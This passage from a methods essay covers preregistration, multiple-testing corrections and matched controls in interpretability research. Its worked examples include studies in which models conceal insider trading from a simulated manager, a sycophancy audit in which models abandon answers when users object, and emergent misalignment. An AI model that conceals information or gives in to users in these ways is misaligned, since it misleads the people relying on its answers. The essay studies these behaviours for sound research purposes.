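The operation swap was a poor test, even though it passed its preregistered threshold three times over. Merin later simulated activations that only mixed the inputs, and these typically scored about 9 points and sometimes 14, above the threshold of 5. The test also failed to detect a value that a model was about to write. Preregistration prevented Merin from adjusting the threshold to fit the result, but didn't ensure that the threshold was sensible.

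The table also includes choices made between experiments, which preregistration doesn't cover. The sum's lead missed a threshold of 15 points, and the next study used a threshold of 2.5, as Merin discloses. The new study used new problems, so luck in the first dataset can't explain its result. But that result, 7.5 points, would have missed the original threshold, and a reader who saw only the second preregistration wouldn't know about the first threshold.

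Replacing a failed control can be a similar problem, because it can amount to trying models until one works. One of the models that Merin chose for validating the revised swap solved only 78% of its problems, below the required 80%. A second model failed an accuracy pilot, and a third, Mistral-7B, passed both the accuracy requirement and the test. The replacement seems fairly harmless, because Merin dropped the first two models for their accuracy at arithmetic and had already finalized the revised test.

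Merin saved each preregistration in a private repository before its run and later published the list of times, but couldn't recover the time of the first run for five studies, so readers can't use the list to confirm that those five plans came first. In one experiment, the saved code required 90% accuracy where the registered plan required 50%, and Merin corrected the code after the first run. It helps to register both the written plan and the code, since they can disagree.

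### Recording deviations

Hardly any project follows its plan exactly. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes five experiments on whether deceptive-looking answers come from a deceptive mechanism. A table lists where the experiments departed from the plan and how this affects each conclusion.

In the third experiment, a simulated trader has used inside information, and its manager asks whether it had any. The models preferred the concealing answer more when the manager didn't already know the truth, by 33 percentage points for Gemma 4 26B and 13 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov also wanted to test whether concealment depended on the trader's profit, but the models often answered check questions about the profit rule wrongly, so that comparison can't show whether profit matters. The original analysis hid the comparison whenever a check failed. Shkolnikov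 now reports it without interpreting it, which is better because hiding failed experiments also leaves them out of the count of experiments run.

Other entries describe a retracted finding, which came from matching the wrong records, and a first run of the fifth experiment that failed its checks. Shkolnikov revised the materials and ran it again. Running an experiment twice can raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to almost 10%, but only if the researcher repeats it because she dislikes the first result. Shkolnikov repeated this one because it had failed its checks, and the second run didn't identify the proposed mechanism either.

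One deviation doesn't seem fully repaired. According to the table, the preregistered comparison for the manager's knowledge covers all the profit rules, and the comparison with profit held neutral is secondary. Yet the 33 and 13 points in the main text are the figures for neutral profit. The effect probably exists under both analyses, but readers have to look elsewhere for the preregistered number.

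The fourth experiment was not preregistered, and Shkolnikov settled some of its analysis rules after data collection had begun. Telling a model to hide its source increased concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving it only a motive to do so. Shkolnikov had set 5 points as the smallest effect of interest. Flexible analysis can easily produce p = 0.04 when there is no effect, but it is much less likely to produce a 48-point difference, so the missing preregistration matters less here than it would for a small effect.

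### The same tests in three families

Even with a complete record, researchers have to decide which tests to correct together as a *family*, a set of tests that share one error rate. The choice affects a result in Merin's project. In one experiment, Merin divided a 5% error rate among five tests, giving 2.5% to the operation swap and 0.625% to each of four interventions, but made no correction across experiments. The final version of the result for Ouro depends on a lead so small that a 99% interval would include zero. A Bonferroni correction for five tests at a 5% overall error rate requires 99% intervals, so the lead would no longer be significant after a correction across even a few of the project's experiments.

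Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tried several families on the same data. They studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to give up its answer when a user objects, and audited a benchmark called SycEval that measures it with scripted objections. Two of their results are useful here:

- Moving a formatting instruction from the objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The p-value for the difference between the models, 26.8 points, is 0.0059.
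- SycEval had found that models give in more when the objection comes before their answer. When both kinds of objection named an answer, Qwen2.5-3B instead agreed with the user 14.3 points less often if the objection came first (p = 0.0162).

They applied the Holm correction to three families. The last two columns give the limit that each p-value had to meet.

| Family | Tests | Instruction position, p = 0.0059 | Timing, p = 0.0162 |
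|---|---|---|---|
| Main hypotheses only | 6 | 0.0167, passes | 0.0250, passes |
| The position experiment | 13 | 0.0042, fails | not in this family |
| Every contrast | 41 | 0.0021, fails | 0.0023, fails |

Gupta and colleagues write that the grouping changes the conclusion about one result, the instruction's position, but their tables show that it also changes the one about timing for Qwen2.5-3B.

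Under Holm's correction, the limit for a p-value depends on how many p-values in the family are at least as large, counting itself. A p-value of 0.0059 passes if that count is at most eight, because 0.05/8 is 0.0063 and 0.05/9 is 0.0056. The count is three among the main hypotheses, 12 in the position experiment and 24 among all the contrasts. Adding tests with smaller p-values therefore doesn't change the limit, while adding tests with larger ones, such as checks that the researchers expected to find nothing, makes it stricter.

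### Four views on correction

One view is that a project should correct across all its tests. The best argument for this is that readers don't know how the researchers chose the results in the abstract, and sometimes the researchers don't know either. Treating all the tests as a single family prevents researchers from choosing a convenient family after seeing the p-values. The correction also requires fewer extra cases than people may expect. If an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting its effect at the 5% level, a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests cuts that chance to about 33%, but roughly doubling the number of cases restores it.

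On this view, neither result in the table survives correction. But it is hard to say which tests "all its tests" should include. A team could relax the limits by splitting its paper in two or running fewer checks. The 41 contrasts include tests of whether removing three exclamation marks matters, and it seems odd that these should weaken the evidence about something else. They also include a second run of the same experiment, and a correction that makes a finding harder to accept because somebody repeated it discourages replication.

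*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* follows a narrower rule, correcting tests together if the researcher could have picked the best result among them. Nadaf compared many interventions on the same misaligned model and could have made any of them the main result, so the study corrects across them. This raises the p-value for removing the persona subspace from 0.0001 to 0.0017, which implies a family of 17 tests. A hypothesis that Nadaf fixed in advance for a separate experiment gets no correction, because there were no other results to choose from.

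This rule addresses the source of the problem, but applying it requires knowing what the researchers could have chosen. Gupta and colleagues ran the multiple-choice version of the position experiment on three models, so there were three pairs to compare. If they had planned to test only the instruction's position, the family would have three tests, and the p-value of 0.0059 would pass even the strictest limit of 0.0167. If they could have reported any of the 13 contrasts, it would fail. They argue that the narrow family matches their claims, but they don't report fixing it in advance. The rule therefore works best with preregistration, which records the alternatives.

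A third view is that separate claims need no correction. Whether a drug causes headaches, for example, doesn't depend on how many other drugs the same team tested. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990) that corrections start from the assumption that chance explains everything, a strange assumption about nature, and that they prevent some false positives only by missing more real effects.

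Mark Rubin made the argument more precise in *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing* (2021) by asking what the researcher will conclude from the tests:

- If one significant result is enough for a joint conclusion, such as "at least one of these heads matters", every test is another chance to be wrong, and the researcher should correct.
- If every test must be significant, as in "the effect occurs in all five models", no correction is needed, because extra tests only make the conclusion harder to reach.
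- If each test supports only its own conclusion, no correction is needed either.

Rubin's distinction exposes a problem in the sycophancy study that has nothing to do with the size of the family. Gupta and colleagues conclude that moving the instruction has opposite effects on the two models. The p-value of 0.0059 shows that the effects differ, which they could also do if both were positive. "Opposite" requires a real increase in one model and a real decrease in the other. The p-values for these are 0.046 and 0.10, so this claim fails without any correction. (An appendix table gives 0.017 instead of 0.10 for the same decrease, and a run at higher numerical precision gave 0.0455.)

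Rothman's view is weakest when readers see only selected results. Each of 40 separate conclusions may have its own valid 5% error rate, but if the abstract mentions only the three most impressive, somebody who reads only the abstract should not judge those three separately from the other 37.

Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima offer a different solution in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012). Instead of making the limits stricter, they estimate all the effects together in a *multilevel model*, which shrinks them towards their average, like the shrinkage correction for steering grids. An estimate with standard error e, in a group whose true effects have standard deviation s, keeps the share

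**s² / (s² + e²)**

of its distance from the average. If the effects hardly differ, all the estimates end up close together and few comparisons look significant. The method also corrects the size of an effect, which Holm doesn't.

A rough calculation, using standard errors inferred from the published p-values, shows how this would change the two results. Timing had effects between −33 and +20 points in the five conditions, so the statistical model estimates large real differences and shrinks the effects very little. The 14.3 points for Qwen2.5-3B change by less than a point. The instruction's position has only three multiple-choice effects, and the one for Qwen2.5-3B is very noisy. It moves about halfway to the average, which reduces the difference between the two language models from 27 points to about 15, with an interval that reaches roughly to zero.

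So the multilevel model supports the timing result, which fails the broadest Holm correction, and gives only weak support to the effect of the instruction's position, which has the smaller p-value. But its estimates are reliable only if the grouping is sensible. Three effects give little information about how much models differ, and the calculation treats all the models as members of one population. Pulling 40 experiments on unrelated questions towards a common average would make little sense.

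Gupta and colleagues also repeated the position experiment with free-form answers, and left it out of every family of tests because it was a replication. The effects again differed between two models, by 6.1 points (p = 0.0475). They say the difference has the same sign as before, but the sign depends on which model's effect is subtracted from the other's. Qwen3-4B had the lower effect in the multiple-choice experiment but the higher one in the repeat, where it was compared with Llama. The repeat supports the claim that the instruction's position matters more for some models than others, but it doesn't confirm the original pattern.

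Rubin's question seems the best place to start because it depends on the claim, not on how much other work is in the same paper. Nadaf's rule also covers an easily missed case, where the claim sounds separate but the researcher chose it from several. Under both approaches, a researcher would correct for the best of 13 contrasts but not for the exclamation marks.

### What a matched control rules out

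Some researchers rely on controls instead of corrections. A *matched control* shares everything with the treatment except the feature under test. In steering experiments, it is usually a random direction of the same length, added at the same layer and position. If the random direction changes the model's answers as much as the real one, any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect.

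Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, show how much this leaves unresolved. They steered four models on multiple-choice questions about social norms, where A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". One of their directions ran from the average activation for taboo behaviour to the average for expected behaviour. After they subtracted the average effect of five random directions of equal length, steering still raised the log-probability of the target letter relative to the starting one by 4.63, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 100.

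Most of the effect in this experiment was a preference for a letter, although the result looks like control over a concept. The preference showed when Gao and colleagues kept the direction fixed and gave the letters new meanings. Averaged over the five other assignments, steering shifted the log-probability by 3.4 towards the original target letter, and by only 0.3 towards the intended meaning. Comparing against random directions couldn't show this, because they have no tendency to favour either the letter or the meaning.

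| Control | What it shares with the treatment | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | layer, position and length | any push of this size has the effect |
| Random direction with the same covariance as the activations | also how activations normally vary | any push along commonly used directions has the effect |
| Reversed direction | also the line along which it pushes | a push either way along this line has the effect |
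| Same direction, new letters | the whole intervention | the direction favours a letter and not a meaning |

The persona subspace study has a similar gap. Its control removed four random dimensions during training, which matched the number of dimensions, the layers and the operation, but not how much of the model's activity the removed dimensions carried. The activations have 5,120 dimensions, so four random ones contain on average only 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of an activation's squared length, and removing them hardly disturbs the model. Nadaf notes that nobody ran a more demanding control, which would remove four dimensions that the model uses as heavily as the persona dimensions.

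A control can also have an effect. When Nadaf stopped fine-tuning from changing certain weight directions, the measure of misalignment fell by 0.541. Protecting random directions also lowered it, by 0.149, with an interval that excluded zero. So over a quarter of the apparent benefit came from restricting the training at all. The estimated effect of choosing those particular directions is the difference, about 0.39, and its interval should include the uncertainty in both numbers.

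### How many random directions?

As with randomised copies of a network, comparing the real direction's rank with B random directions can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1).

| Random directions | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 799 | 0.00125 |

A comparison with five random directions can't give a p-value below 1/6, however large the real direction's effect is and however many prompts the researcher tests. Testing more prompts makes the estimate for each direction more precise, but it doesn't add directions. The last row shows what a single experiment would need to pass a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests.

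Gao and colleagues subtract the average of the five random directions instead of using ranks, and compute an interval by resampling groups of related questions. That interval is valid for new questions with these five directions, but it doesn't account for how the average would change with five others. If the effects of single random directions have standard deviation σ, the average of five has a standard error of σ/√5, or about 0.45σ. This hardly matters when the effect is as large as 4.63 and random directions do little, but it could matter for a small effect.

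A researcher with only five random directions can also assume that their effects follow a normal distribution and measure how many standard deviations the real direction's effect lies from their mean. With five directions, the distance must exceed 2.78 × √(1 + 1/5) = 3.0 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level, and with ten it must exceed 2.4. The assumption is plausible for gentle steering, where doubling a push roughly doubles its effect, but doubtful at high strengths, where only some of the random directions may make the model's text incoherent.

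When random controls are nearly all alike, adding more doesn't help much. A hundred random sets of four dimensions would probably all leave the misalignment rate near 27.5%. The p-value would fall to 0.01, but we still wouldn't know whether removing any heavily used dimensions would have worked just as well.

### Controls and the search

In the earlier examples, the best of 20 equally good settings looked about 11 percentage points better than it was. A random-direction control doesn't correct for this if the researcher tests it only at the winning setting.

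Suppose a researcher tests a direction that is no better than a random one. She tries it at 20 combinations of layer and strength and keeps the combination with the highest score. She then tests 19 random directions at that setting only and declares success if her direction outscores them all, expecting a 5% false-positive rate. If the scores are independent and have the same distribution at every setting, each of the 20 + 19 = 39 scores is equally likely to be the highest. Twenty of them belong to her direction, so she declares success 20/39, or 51%, of the time.

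Now suppose she puts every random direction through the same search and keeps its best score. The real direction accounts for 20 of the 400 scores, so if it is no better than a random direction, it has the highest score 20/400, or 5%, of the time. This takes 20 times as many control runs, but the false-positive rate is correct. Permutation tests that use the maximum score work for the same reason.

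Random directions tested as controls at the winning setting can still reveal a layer so sensitive that any push changes the answer. These controls account for real differences between settings but not for luck in choosing among them. Testing on fresh prompts removes that luck with less computation, and it is then enough to run the controls at one setting.

The search can involve more than layers and strengths. If the researcher tried six ways of computing the direction, three models and two scoring rules, they should search the same options for each control. In practice nobody can reproduce every informal choice that led to a result, which is another reason to freeze the procedure and run it on new data.

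### Using controls to measure the error rate

Controls can show whether a test at the 5% level really has a 5% false positive rate, but they don't reduce the number of false positives to expect across a project. If 40 experiments each compare a useless direction with a random one at that level, two will look significant on average.

To check, the researcher runs the complete analysis on cases where she knows there is nothing to find and counts the false positives. Merin did this with the simulated datasets that mix the inputs without computing anything. After Merin set the threshold for the revised operation swap, none of 420 new datasets passed. The Wilson interval is 0% to 0.9%, so 40 uses of the test on such data should produce at most about 0.4 false positives instead of two. On a different kind of problem, 1 of 270 passed, with an interval of 0.1% to 2.1%.

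Under the preregistered rule, that one pass made the test "not specific". This seems harsh for a rate of 0.4%, and Merin notes that requiring a minimum signal strength would have excluded the case. But Merin hadn't registered that requirement, so Merin kept the verdict. A bigger worry is whether the simulations resemble real activations. The original threshold of 5 points also looked reasonable until Merin simulated a kind of mixing that could pass it.

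### When preregistration or controls are enough

A team that has preregistered and reported all 40 of its experiments, with random directions as controls, may still need to correct for multiple testing, depending on what it wants to claim.

| Claim | Is preregistration enough? | Are matched controls enough? |
|---|---|---|
| "The effect we named in advance occurred" | yes, if the paper reports every registered test | no, but they help to identify the cause |
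| "This direction does more than a random one" | yes, if it also fixed the direction and the setting | yes, with enough controls and fresh prompts |
| "All five models show the effect" | yes, if each test passes at the 5% level | only if all five models beat their own controls |
| "The best of our 20 settings works" | no, unless the team tests the winner on fresh prompts | only if every control went through the same search |
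| "At least one of our 40 experiments found an effect" | no, it needs a correction across all 40 | only if the team compares the best of 40 with the best of 40 control experiments |
| "Most of our 12 significant results are real" | no, it needs control of the false discovery rate | no, unless they measure how often the tests give false positives |

For an "at least one" claim, the smallest of the 40 p-values has to be below 0.05/40, or 0.00125. This limit still applies if the team registered all 40 hypotheses, because it could have based the same claim on any of them. A claim can be a "best of" claim without using those words. If the researcher chose layer 23 because it scored highest, "Steering at layer 23 corrects a quarter of the errors" has to be treated as a claim about the best result in the whole grid.

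The requirement in the first row, that the paper reports every registered test, is easy to overlook. A team can preregister 40 experiments separately and publish only the three that worked. Each of the three has a real registration date, a fixed analysis and a valid test, but the reader is no better off than if the team had tried 40 analyses and reported the best three. A public list of all the registrations, with the outcome of each, solves this problem and takes almost no work.
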